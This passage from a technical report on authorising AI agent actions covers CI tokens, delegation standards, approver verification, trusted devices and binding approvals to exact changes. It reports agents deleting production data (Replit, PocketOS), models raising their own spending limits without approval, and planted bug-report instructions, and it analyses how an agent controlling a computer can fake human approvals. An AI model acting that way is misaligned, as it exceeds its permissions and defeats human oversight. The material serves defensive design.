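Independent rebuilding is more promising. SLSA describes outside parties who build the same source on their own machines and publish the result. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives identical output, a package with injected code will differ from the rebuilt one. Rebuilding takes time and a second set of infrastructure, but it is practical for something as small as an authority's image.

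TanStack concluded that once a company configures trusted publishing, "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token". It is considering a return to short-lived tokens with manual review, or a check that detects releases from an unexpected step. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack has already removed the unsafe workflow patterns and tightened control over publishing. TanStack also plans to scan workflows automatically and assign owners to the workflow files, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

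The attack also shows a limit of replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived ones, because expiry gave no protection against code already running where the platform issues new tokens.

### An agent inside the trusted job

The same weakness exists without an attacker when a company runs an AI agent as a step in a CI job, for example to repair failing tests. In GitHub Actions, the whole job gets permission to request an OIDC token, so any step can request one, and so can any command the agent runs.

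If the rental company adds an agent to its deployment job, the agent's requests meet the trust rule because they come from the correct repository, branch, workflow and environment. If the agent then misreads an error and decides to delete the booking database, AWS receives the deletion request from the production role, and the log shows the approved workflow. Instructions planted in a bug report could lead to the same deletion and the same log entry.

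It is better to run the agent in a separate job that cannot request tokens, and then deploy from another job whose steps people have written and reviewed. This privilege separation depends on passing as little as possible between the two jobs. TanStack's developers had tried to confine untrusted code to a job with few permissions, but the separation was incomplete.

The deploying job still has to accept something the agent produced, so the company should also limit the role. A job that updates the booking program should have no permission to delete its database.

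### Acting for a person

Agents often work for a particular person, and the authority then needs to identify both the agent and the person. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use the person's credentials. The agent can then do everything the person can do, and every log entry names the person rather than the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu describe this loss of attribution.

Alternatively, the agent can carry its own identity alongside the person's, using the existing OAuth Token Exchange standard. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to clean up old storage volumes, the agent's request can identify both the agent and the engineer.

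1. The agent sends an authorisation server two tokens, one that represents the engineer and one that represents the agent.
2. The server verifies both and checks whether this agent may act for this engineer.
3. It returns a new token that names the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token works only for the storage service, covers only the permissions the task needs, and soon expires.
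4. The storage service checks the permissions and records both names.

The standard also allows the server to return a token that names only the engineer. The storage service could not then distinguish the agent from the engineer, so a company has to configure the exchange to keep both identities.

GitLab, another platform that hosts code and runs pipelines, has a feature called composite identity that works on the same principle. A request from its agent carries the identity of the agent's service account and that of the person who started the task. GitLab allows an action only if both have permission:

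allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions

If an action requires both the person and the agent's account to have permission, the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. If an engineer can delete production volumes but the agent's account can change only staging, the agent cannot delete a production volume. If a junior colleague uses an agent with wide permissions, the colleague's limits still apply. This prevents the problem in Hardy's compiler story, in which a program used its own permissions to do something its user could not. The benefit is smaller if an administrator gives the agent's account access to everything, because the person's permissions are then the only limit.

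Delegation tokens can also pass through several services, as when an agent calls a tool that calls the storage service. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a tool should not forward the token it received, since a thief who finds it in a log could use it for something else. They say the tool should exchange it for a new token for the next service. Within a single service, they suggest a transaction token, which is valid only for one operation and its details, such as the amount of a payment.

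A log entry that names both the engineer and the agent shows that the engineer let this agent act and that the agent's request was within the permitted range, but not that the engineer wanted a particular volume deleted.

### The IETF draft on agent identity

Kasselman and colleagues aim to combine existing standards, chiefly SPIFFE and OAuth, instead of inventing a protocol for agents. They treat an agent as a workload like any other. Each agent has exactly one identifier and proves its identity with short-lived credentials. When it acts for a person, its access token names the agent as the client and the person as the subject. They call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

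Two of the draft's rules go beyond ordinary workload identity. One forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that planted text cannot make the model reveal or use them. The program around the model has to hold the credentials and attach them to requests. This is difficult for coding agents, which can often read files and settings on the machine where that program runs.

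The other concerns confirmation. If an agent's own interface asks the user to approve a step, the answer does not count as authorisation under the draft. The agent has to go back to the authorisation server, which can contact the user separately, such as through an app on their phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol they recommend for this does not fit well when confirmation becomes necessary mid-task, and that it may need further work.

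The draft does not cover some of the most difficult questions, including how to translate a task such as "clean up old volumes" into specific permissions and what format policies should use.

The draft is also some way from being a standard. Authors at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity published the first version in March 2026, and authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by the July revision. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, has since adopted the draft, and the IETF's record, last updated on 9 September, lists the original as replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change considerably.

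Other proposals already build on it. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton (2026), who works at Anthropic, adapts the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Every agent has an identifier that the platform never reassigns, so a new agent cannot inherit the permissions of a retired one. To get access, the agent presents a grant signed by the platform's issuer for that customer. The service has to set up that issuer as trusted only once.

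### Requiring signed statements before a deployment

Even perfect proof of identity does not show that a deployment is ready. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring an agent to collect evidence of readiness from separate sources. The proposal is based on how doctors prescribe controlled drugs. Nobody examines the doctor's reasoning each time, but the prescription requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence.

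For a software deployment, the procedure is as follows.

1. The agent asks an authority, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls the hub, for permission to deploy. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it requires.
2. The agent takes the identifier to the CI system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each one checks its own condition and signs the result with its own key, along with the identifier and an expiry time.
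3. The agent delivers the statements to the hub. It cannot forge them because it does not hold the signing keys.
4. The hub verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and refuses the request if anything is missing or wrong.
5. The hub applies a fixed rule to the results. If the rule permits the deployment, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a token limited to that action. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that others can check.

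In the published example, the rule requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. It also requires at least two approvals, no unresolved review comments, and no known vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

This rule would have blocked the TanStack releases because the tests had failed, provided that npm accepted packages only through the hub and the attacker's code could not reach the CI system's signing key. If the malware had not broken the tests, the code-review statement would also have been genuine, because the reviewed source was clean. The outcome would then have depended on whether the scanner examined the finished packages or only the source.

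The hub can also sign a receipt for each completed action, and the rules for later actions can require that receipt. A company could, for example, refuse to delete any volume without a receipt for a recent backup. With such a rule, PocketOS might have lost at most a few hours of data to the agent's mistake, provided the backup was stored separately from the volume.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype and acknowledges its limits. The hub verifies who signed a statement, but not whether it is true. Facts can change between the check and the deployment, although short expiry times reduce this risk. An agent can meet every condition for an action that nobody wanted, or reach a harmful result through several steps that each look legitimate. Collecting the statements also takes time and engineering work, so the method suits rare, serious actions better than routine ones.

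The sources may be less independent than they appear. In many companies, one platform stores the code, records the reviews, runs the tests and scans for vulnerabilities. An administrator of that platform could influence all three statements.

In the example, the CI system's signed statement also lacks a digest of the software it tested. The statement contains the test result, the coverage and the request's identifier. Unless every source looks up the exact version under that identifier, the tests, the reviews and the scan could each refer to a different version.

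## Verifying the person who approves

Salfeld-Nebgen's hub can require a signed statement that two people approved a deployment. The code-review system signs that statement, so the statement shows that the system recorded two approvals but not who gave them. Stronger evidence of who approved has to come from the approvers themselves.

The phrase "a verified human approved" combines four claims, and each needs its own support.

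| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This account approved | A login | Another person or a program may be using the session |
| This key signed | A passkey | Somebody else may have the device or a copy of the key |
| A living person was present | A touch or biometric check on the device | It may have been a different person |
| This particular person approved | Identity proofing at enrolment, followed by a biometric check for each approval | The proofing may have been careless, or the device may accept a second person's fingerprint |

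Identity proofing means establishing who somebody is, for example from a passport or a personnel file. Enrolment links a person's key to their account.

Companies often have good evidence for one claim about an approval and assume the rest. Suppose an operations manager at the car rental company logs in each morning and approves deletions by clicking a button. The company has evidence only that the approvals came from the manager's account. A passkey signature on each deletion would add evidence that a particular key was used, and usually that somebody was present. It would be evidence that the manager approved the deletion only if a colleague had checked at enrolment whose key it was.

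### Levels for logins and levels for identities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades logins and identity checks separately. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for government systems, set three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3, which grade the evidence that the person logging in controls the account's devices or secrets. Another volume sets three identity assurance levels (IALs) for how well the service knows who the person is. *What Are NIST AAL Levels?*, a guide from ScrambleID, a company that sells login technology, points out that the two scales can vary independently. Someone whose identity has not been properly checked can therefore log in with the best hardware available.

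At AAL2, NIST requires two different factors, such as a device and a PIN. The service must also offer an option that resists phishing, where an impostor's website captures a person's login. AAL3 requires phishing resistance and a private key that cannot leave its hardware. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* excludes synced passkeys from AAL3 because a cloud service copies them between a person's devices.

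The same requirements prohibit some methods that companies use for approvals, including login codes sent by email and phone notifications that merely ask the user to compare two codes and tap "approve". The notifications are prohibited because people who receive enough of them sometimes approve one to make them stop. Codes that a person copies by hand from an app are allowed at the lower levels, but they do not count as phishing-resistant because they are not tied to a particular session.

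AAL3 also requires what NIST calls authentication intent. The person has to respond to each request, for example by pressing a button, which makes it harder for malware to use the key unnoticed. A face scan alone does not always show intent, because a phone's camera can capture its owner's face while they are doing something else.

NIST accepts biometric checks only in combination with a physical device. The system must not wrongly match an impostor more than once in 10,000 attempts, and the service must offer an alternative such as a PIN. A colleague who borrowed the device and knew the PIN could therefore sign even at AAL3.

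Most applications receive no information about how well anyone checked a person's identity. MacGuire (2026) observes in *xChk* that an ordinary login token looks the same whether the person only used a company account or also showed government ID and passed a live face check. MacGuire's login service, xChk, lists each proof as a separate claim and lets each application decide which combination is enough. An authority could require both an identity document and a passkey from anyone who approves deletions.

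For high-risk actions, xChk prompts the approver to use a passkey and then stores a record that includes the approver's identifier. As MacGuire defines it, the record contains a code computed with a shared secret key, not the approver's own signature. An auditor who has only this record must trust xChk about who approved the action.

### What a passkey signs

Passkeys use WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The current version, *Web Authentication* (2026), was published in August. At enrolment, the approver's device creates a key pair for one website, keeps the private key and gives the website the public key. The device can be a phone, a chip in a laptop or a security key (a small gadget that plugs into a computer). When the website later needs a signature, the device signs with the private key.

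1. The service sends the browser a challenge, usually a fresh random number.
2. The browser puts the challenge into a record called the client data, together with the website's origin, such as https://rentals.example. It hashes this record and passes the hash and the website's domain to the device.
3. The device finds a key for that domain and asks the person for a touch, a PIN or a biometric check.
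4. The device assembles its own record, the authenticator data. This contains a hash of the domain, a set of yes-or-no flags and a counter. The device then signs both records.
5. The service verifies the signature with the public key from enrolment, and checks the challenge, the origin and the flags.

In the notation used earlier, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*sk*, authenticator data || H(client data))

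As in the Agent Authenticator, the challenge guards against reused signatures and the counter guards against copied keys, although some devices leave the counter at zero. The origin protects against phishing, because a signature made on an impostor's website includes that site's origin and the real website rejects it.

The user presence flag shows that somebody touched the device or did something equivalent, and the user verification flag shows that a PIN or biometric check succeeded. The device does this check itself and sends the service only the result. W3C states that user verification does not identify anyone. If two signatures from the same key both have the user verification flag, they came from the same "user", but W3C treats several people who share a device as one user, and many devices let a second person add a fingerprint.

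Two more flags concern copying. One permanently records whether the key may ever leave the device that created it, and the other records whether a backup exists now. An authority that wants each key to stay on one device can refuse any key with the first of these flags set.

The flags are only as reliable as the device that sets them. W3C allows ordinary software to act as the device, so a program on the agent's machine could set every flag with no person present. With device attestation, a key that the manufacturer installed signs the new public key and the device's model at enrolment, so the service can accept only models it trusts. This attestation is evidence about a key and the hardware that holds it, unlike gateway attestation, which measures the gateway's software.

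A passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it. Security keys usually have no screen, so the browser shows the prompt. The browser sends the device only a hash of the client data, and the contents can't be read back from a hash, so the device cannot distinguish a login from the deletion of a database. W3C therefore overstates what the signature shows about an approval when it describes it as evidence that the user consented to a specific transaction, such as a purchase.

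A service can use the digest of an action as the challenge, as Ganesan proposes, so that the signature covers only that action. The person still has to rely on the computer's screen to learn what the action is, and the service has to rely on the browser to report the origin. Neither the digest nor the origin offers protection if the agent controls the browser.

### When the agent controls the approver's computer

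*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) examines which arrangements can prove human approval under those conditions. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that an agent cannot take over.

Their model starts with three parties: a person, a platform and a service. The platform is the person's computer, and the agent controls it completely. The service is honest and decides whether an action may run, so it corresponds to the authority. The parties send messages over channels that differ in what the agent can do to them.

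| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The agent can delay or drop messages on every channel, so no protocol in this model guarantees that an approval will arrive.

A protocol must be *complete*, meaning that the service accepts a genuine approval when nobody interferes. It must also be *approval-binding*, meaning that the service accepts an approval for an action only if the person received a request for exactly that action and agreed to it.

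Breckenridge and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that no protocol can be both complete and approval-binding if everything between the person and the service passes through the platform. In their proof, the agent runs its own copy of the steps an approving person would follow. The copy agrees to the request, which the real person never receives. The service gets the same messages as in a genuine approval, so a complete protocol has to accept them and therefore isn't approval-binding. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the service still can't distinguish the two cases.

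The proof assumes that the person has no secret that the platform lacks. The person also enrols through the platform, so they cannot acquire such a secret during enrolment. The theorem would not cover a password that the person and the service agreed face to face, but that password would stop being secret as soon as the person typed it on the agent's machine.

Many approval systems have this layout, including the permission prompts in common agent programs. The theorem does not mean that they all fail in practice, because it assumes complete control of the computer, which their makers try to prevent. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that sandboxes and restricted permissions are often effective, but consider them a weak foundation. In their experiment, nine of ten models raised their own spending limit without the owner's approval in at least one run, with no attacker involved.

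### Two conditions on a trusted device

The obvious remedy is a fourth party, a device outside the agent's control that can keep secrets and sign messages. Theorem 7 shows that such a device is not always enough. A complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can send the device something the agent cannot forge.
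2. The service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

If the first condition fails, the agent can impersonate the person to the device. If the second fails, the agent can impersonate the device to the service, which then enrols the agent's key.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient by giving a protocol for each case. Suppose the service receives a request to delete a storage volume and the device has a private screen. The device displays the request with a fresh code. If the person agrees, they type the code into the laptop, and the device signs only after the laptop passes the code back. The agent controls the laptop, but it can't see the code until the person types it, so it can't approve the request without them.

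Alternatively, the person enters the request on the device's own keypad. It then doesn't matter what the laptop displays, because the device signs only what the person entered.

There are also two ways to enrol a device. The device can send its public key over a channel the agent cannot alter, or the service can send the device a secret that the agent cannot read, which the device then uses to authenticate its key.

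These proofs assume that signatures can't be forged and random codes can't be guessed, so they give no probabilities. They also don't cover whether the person reads the request, so an approver who agrees to everything still satisfies the definition.

### Which devices meet the conditions

A service cannot observe these channels, so it has to infer them from evidence about the device. The second condition depends mainly on device attestation, because without it the service cannot distinguish a key made in the device from one the agent made.

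The first condition depends on the screen and the buttons. A button press conveys only that the person agreed, not what they agreed to, so it needs a trusted display, which is a screen whose content the agent can neither alter nor imitate. A keypad does not need a trusted display if the person enters the whole request on it.

Breckenridge and colleagues also distinguish two levels of protection. The weak level holds only if the person is honest and would never give the key away. The strong level holds even if the person tries to let the agent approve on their behalf, which requires a key that its owner cannot extract. The ratings below follow their analysis of each device.

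| Device | Display | Input | Key | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | Agent can imitate the message | Typed on the agent's machine | None | None |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | Shows a code, not the action | Typed on the agent's machine | A shared secret that can be copied | None |
| Push-approval app (Duo Mobile) | Phone screen, assumed to be trusted | Biometric check | Stays on the phone, but the service gets no proof of this | None |
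| World app, which holds a proof that its owner is a unique person | Trusted only for actions registered beforehand | Tap on the screen | Attested if the service demands it | None |
| Security key without a screen | None | Physical touch | Attested, cannot be extracted | None |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key derived from the recovery phrase | Own screen | Physical buttons | Attested, but its owner can copy it | Weak |
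| Ledger hardware wallet, key built into the device | Own screen | Buttons or own touchscreen | Attested, cannot be extracted | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman, a bank-issued token | Own screen | Own keypad and buttons | Attested, cannot be extracted | Strong |
| Countersign, a prototype phone app | Phone screen, if the operating system is intact | Biometric check | Attested, cannot be extracted | Strong |

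A security key with a PIN can meet AAL3, NIST's highest level for logins, but it gives no protection here because it cannot show the person what they are approving. The NIST levels concern who is logging in, not whether that person agreed to a particular message, which is the subject of the theorems. Requiring AAL3 for approvers therefore protects a company well against stolen passwords and phishing, but very little against an agent that controls the approver's laptop.

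The push app fails only on the second condition. Its maker may check that each key comes from a genuine copy of the app, but the service receives only an "allow" or "deny", with no evidence of this. A service that trusts the maker to make these checks could get strong protection on Android. Because the app is closed source, Breckenridge and colleagues had to assume that it signs what it displays, so the app's rating is less certain than the others.

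Hardware wallets, which people buy to protect cryptocurrency, have the necessary hardware. Ledger's wallet is rated strong based on what its hardware could support, but its current apps don't provide this, so a company would have to write its own. The rating drops to weak if the key is derived from the recovery phrase, because the owner can use the phrase to recreate the key on another machine.

### Countersign

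Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that an ordinary phone can meet both conditions. At enrolment, the app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the public key to the service with evidence from Google or Apple. To approve an action, the person reads it on the phone and scans their fingerprint or face. The phone then uses the key to sign exactly the text on the screen. The method is not hard to build, since its core takes about 800 lines of code on the service's side and about 150 in each of the Android and iPhone apps.

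The Android version has the better evidence. Google's certificates show that the key is in secure hardware, that each use requires a biometric check, and which app created the key. A separate verdict, renewed for every approval, reports whether the app is genuine and the operating system is unmodified. This verdict describes the operating system as it was when the phone last started, so it would not detect a later compromise.

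Apple's evidence does not show whether somebody has jailbroken the iPhone (removed its built-in restrictions). The service also has to rely on the app to require a biometric check for each signature. The table rates both versions as strong, but on an iPhone this rating depends on an assumption that the service cannot verify. Somebody who wants to hand approvals to an agent has a motive to violate that assumption.

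On both phones, the operating system controls the display. Android once had a feature called Protected Confirmation, which used secure hardware to draw the prompt and sign what it had drawn. Google dropped it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues want phone makers to bring it back.

The phone also has to stay outside the agent's control. This is no longer safe to assume of every phone, because some agents operate phone apps for their users. Someone who approves privileged actions would do better with a phone that no agent can use, or with a dedicated token.

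### Approvers who give the key away

A busy approver who wants the agent to handle approvals can easily give it access to an inbox that receives codes, or put a synced passkey on its machine. Every signature will then verify, and the log will show that the approver agreed to each action. If something goes wrong, the approver can blame the agent, and nobody can prove otherwise.

Strong protection of the key removes that excuse. If the key cannot leave the device and each signature requires a physical act, an approval shows that a person performed the act. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that this evidence could help companies comply with laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, but acknowledge that it would not prove the person paid attention. They also do not consider that someone could build a machine to press the button.

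An approver can still lend the device to a colleague. Only a biometric check for each approval would prevent this, and only if the colleague's fingerprint is not on the device. A company that issues the devices can forbid additional fingerprints and the PIN alternative, but this would break NIST's rule that people must always have a non-biometric option. People whose fingerprints scan badly need that option, so a better policy might be to allow the PIN and treat lending the device as misconduct.

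### Enrolment

Each check after enrolment compares a signature with the public key on file, so whoever controls enrolment decides whose approvals are accepted. If an agent or an intruder registers a key in the operations manager's name, approvals signed with that key will pass the checks on challenge, origin and signature. Device attestation excludes keys that exist only in software, but anyone can buy a genuine device of the right model.

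The theorems do not solve this problem, because they model one person and one device. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the set-up links the device to a particular person. They suggest enrolling the device from a session that began before the agent could control the computer, or having the device collect biometric information that the service can check. The first option is difficult if an agent has been running on the approver's laptop for months.

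W3C describes how an employer might mail a new member of staff a security key with a passkey already on it and send a temporary PIN by a separate route. Somebody who intercepts the parcel won't have the PIN. For the few people who approve deletions, an in-person meeting is better and hardly more work. A colleague checks the approver's identity against the personnel file and watches them register the device on a computer that no agent uses.

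The first time a key sets the user-verification flag to report a successful PIN or biometric check, the service has no established reason to trust that check. W3C also recommends confirming it with another factor of equal strength before counting it towards later logins.

Approvers lose phones, and enrolling a replacement has to be as strict as the original enrolment, or an attacker can report a lost phone and enrol their own device. Countersign has no recovery procedure yet, and Breckenridge and colleagues note that one would have to repeat something like enrolment. Many push-approval apps fall back on text messages or restore their keys from a backup. If a company enrols its approvers face to face but resets their keys after an email to the help desk, its approvals are only as secure as email. Giving each approver a second device at the first meeting avoids most of these resets.

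### One person with two accounts

Requiring two approvals does not ensure that a second person approves if both accounts belong to the same person. W3C says that one person may have several accounts with a service. A single phone can hold a separate passkey for each account, and the signatures come from keys that look unrelated.

Device attestation rarely reveals whether two keys belong to the same person, since it normally identifies only the phone's model, and many colleagues have the same model. The standard allows an organisation to request evidence that identifies the individual device. This would show that two keys came from one phone, but it would not help if the person owned two phones. For public services, NIST advises against preventing several people from registering the same device, because families share phones. That advice is reasonable for a tax website, but it is wrong for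 a system in which the registered people can approve deletions.

The authority therefore has to count people, not keys or accounts. Let person(*k*) be the person who enrolled key *k*. The condition for two independent approvals is

|{person(*k*) : *k* signed the action} \ {requester}| ≥ 2

In words, the authority collects everyone whose key signed the action, removes the person who requested it and checks that at least two different people remain. Cryptography establishes which keys signed, but the function person(*k*) matches each key to a person using a list that somebody compiled at enrolment. One false entry in that list can make one person count as two.

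A company can manage its list of approvers because its personnel records already distinguish its employees. It can allow each employee at most one approver account and regularly check the accounts against those records. World, the system behind the World app, scans people's irises to prevent anyone from getting two credentials. It addresses the harder problem of recognising duplicates among strangers, which a company with twelve approvers does not have.

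### Approval by several people

All the evidence described so far can be genuine even when the decision is wrong. Ganesan's threat model for the Agent Authenticator excludes anyone who knowingly approves a harmful action. No hardware can detect such a person, but a second approver can sometimes stop them.

Requiring more than one approver follows the same idea as Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys. A company usually names *n* approvers and requires *m* of them to approve an action. Separation of duties goes further by assigning the steps of a sensitive process to people with different roles. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to clean up storage, the owner of the booking system might approve the deletion, and the security team might enrol the approvers. Two engineers from the same team could satisfy a two-approval rule, but they probably share a deadline and any mistaken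 belief about which volume is in use.

A second approver prevents more mistakes if they check independently of the first. Suppose each approver misses one wrong deletion in ten. If their checks are independent, both miss one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second approver accepts whatever the first has accepted, the rate stays at one in ten. The real rate lies somewhere in between. The authority can encourage independence by hiding the first decision until the second person has made theirs.

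Ganesan limits fresh approvals to listed actions because people tire of prompts, but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people read the prompts that remain. Requiring a second approver doubles the number of prompts that staff have to read, which is another reason to require one only for actions that nobody can undo.

Identity checks don't detect coercion, because a person who approves under threat still produces a valid signature, with the right key, a real fingerprint and a verified identity. If the action needs two approvers, ideally in different places, an attacker has to threaten both, and either can raise the alarm. A waiting period before the action runs gives them time to do so.

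Two people who collude can defeat a rule that requires two approvers. Requiring a third means more people must collude, and choosing approvers from teams with different interests makes collusion less likely. Strong evidence of who approved an action also deters collusion, because approvers cannot later claim that an agent signed for them. The company can make collusion more difficult and easier to prosecute with these measures, but it cannot rule it out.

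Each approver needs their own trusted device. If both use computers that the agent controls, the argument behind Theorem 4 applies to the pair, because the agent can imitate two people as easily as one. If only one has a trusted device, the other approver adds no protection against the agent but may still notice a mistake.

The list of approvers needs the same protection as an attested authority's list of trusted measurements, because an administrator who can enrol approvers without anyone else's agreement can invent a colleague and approve actions under both identities. Adding an approver or replacing an approver's device should therefore require several people. One person can safely remove an approver, as long as the authority refuses actions when too few approvers remain.

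Requiring more people also makes it harder to get an answer. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, a rule that requires both of two named people can be met 81% of the time. A rule that requires any two of three can be met 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single approver. A small pool of approvers is therefore more practical than a fixed pair. AWS offers this kind of control as multi-party approval.

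A company as small as PocketOS may have only one person who understands the database. A second approver who cannot judge the request would mostly slow approvals down, and the company would gain more from a delay before deletions take effect and a separate backup.

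## Tying an approval to the exact change

Even if an approver has a verified identity and a trusted phone, the authority can still carry out something they never approved. Suppose an agent at the car rental company asks to delete a staging volume. The authority files this as request 512, and the operations manager reads it and signs "approve request 512". The agent then changes the request to name the production volume. If the authority checks only that somebody approved number 512, it deletes the booking database, even though the manager read the original request in full, the signature is genuine, and the log records the right person.

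Action binding closes this gap by making an approval valid only for the exact action whose digest the approver signed.

### The steps of action binding

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to test this kind of approval. For a deletion, it would work as follows.

1. The gateway rewrites the agent's request in one canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same bytes.
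2. It computes a digest of that text.
3. It shows the approver the action on their phone, in words it generates from the canonical text.
4. If the approver agrees, the phone's passkey signs a challenge that includes the digest.
5. The gateway carries out the copy of the action it stored at the start, not whatever the agent sends next.
6. It marks the approval as used and refuses it from then on.

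Slightly simplified, the digest and the challenge are

*h* = H(canonical action)

*c* = H(*h*, request identifier, nonce)

The canonical form is necessary because two programs can write the same request differently, for example with the volume before or after the operation, and so produce different digests. A published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes the order of the fields and the format of numbers. Microsoft's design for agent approvals writes decimal numbers in the style of one programming language, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would give a different digest in a verifier written in another language. The verifier would then refuse a valid approval, which is inconvenient but safe.

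ASU leaves the agent's explanation of the request out of the canonical text because the explanation doesn't affect what the gateway executes. It also rejects any field it does not recognise, so an agent can't add an instruction that the approver's screen isn't designed to show.

If the agent then submits a request naming a different volume, the new digest doesn't match the approved one and the change doesn't go ahead. Marking the approval as used has to be a single indivisible operation, or two requests that arrive together could both use it.

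An unchanged request can also become wrong while it waits. The manager might approve a deletion at ten o'clock because no server is using the volume, and a colleague might attach it to a server at five past. The digest would still match, because it covers only the request. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of university lecture slides, recommends writing preconditions, such as the volume being unused, into the request and checking them again immediately before execution. If one has changed, the system stops and prepares a new request. In the slides' sample code, an approval expires after 15 minutes.

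The slides also warn against approving a goal instead of an effect. Approving "Clean up old volumes" leaves the agent to choose the targets after the person has agreed. In their example, an agent on Replit, a coding platform, erased live records of about 1,200 executives in July 2025 during a declared code freeze, and nobody had seen the exact database change before it ran.

Binding works well against changes made after the approval. In scripted tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a compromised agent tried several ways to alter, reuse or extend approvals. Every attempt succeeded when the approval covered only a session or run, and none succeeded against ASU. The gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and about as long to verify the passkey's signature, excluding network delays and the person's decision time.

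They also proved ASU's binding property with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols for any number of sessions. The proof that a person approved any action that ran needs three assumptions: only the owner of a device can enrol its first key, the page shows the same action that the device signs, and the person decides from the gateway's description rather than the agent's. When they removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. A signature cannot establish the last two assumptions, because they concern what the person sees and reads.

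### The payment rule

Security engineers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that a signature cover exactly what the signer saw. The requirement fails when the screen is controlled by someone who would gain from a mismatch. An agent is usually in that position, because it writes the text in the chat or terminal where the approval request appears.

European payment law ties an approval to a specific payment through a requirement called dynamic linking, which a 2018 Commission regulation applies to remote electronic payments. The regulation's chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the provider may accept only a code that matches what the payer originally agreed to. If a customer approves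 €500 for a garage, a thief who intercepts the code can't use it to send €5,000 or to pay somebody else. A login code from an authenticator app would work equally well for any payment.

The rule is harder to apply to a batch of payments, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), one batch file might list thousands of accounts. A computer can easily hash such a file, but the payer can't usefully read it, so the code could be tied to exactly the right list and still be little evidence that anybody had checked it.

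Within a company, too, the payment sent can differ from the one approved. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, describes two managers who approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company sends to the bank. ChainIT sells a remedy, but the problem exists independently of its product and can arise without AI agents.

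### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The money was in a cold wallet, which Bybit kept offline except when moving funds. At least three authorised people had to sign each transfer, using web software from another company, Safe{Wallet}.

On the day of the theft, Bybit (2025) announced that it had happened during a routine transfer and that the attack had "masked the signing interface". Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in remarks Blockworks published the same day that all the signers had seen the correct address. The MSMT, a joint team of eleven states that monitors sanctions against North Korea, later reported that the thieves had deceived a Safe{Wallet} developer, got into that company's systems and altered the page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The signers saw a routine internal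 transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. By September the thieves had converted all the money to cash.

An identity check would have found nothing wrong, because enough authorised people signed with their own keys. According to Bybit, two outside forensic firms found no sign of a compromise in its own systems. The signatures covered exactly the transaction that ran, so cryptographic binding worked too. The fault was entirely in the display, and requiring a fourth or fifth signer would probably not have helped if they had all relied on the same page.

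It is less clear whether the signers could have noticed the change. They used hardware wallets, and an expert cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says that they approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) are more sympathetic in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. They reconstructed what a hardware wallet would have shown for the genuine and altered transactions. The two displays differed slightly, but the important part was a long string of code that few people could interpret, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of a similar form in January. The researchers don't know which devices the signers used, so their reconstruction shows only what was probably on the screen.

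A trusted display is of little use if the approver can't understand what it shows. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that allowed only ordinary transfers, which a device can describe in plain words. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. A rule that the cold wallet may only send money to Bybit's own addresses would not have relied on anyone reading the display correctly.

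The MSMT also describes a similar case before Bybit, the theft of $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024. The transaction needed four signatures. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three WazirX devices that signed it, and security researchers suspect that the signers received an altered request.

### Who writes the description

The Bybit signers relied on a description that the thieves controlled. An approver who reads an agent's summary of its own request relies on the agent in the same way. Kodathala and colleagues tested how much it helps to have trusted code write the description instead.

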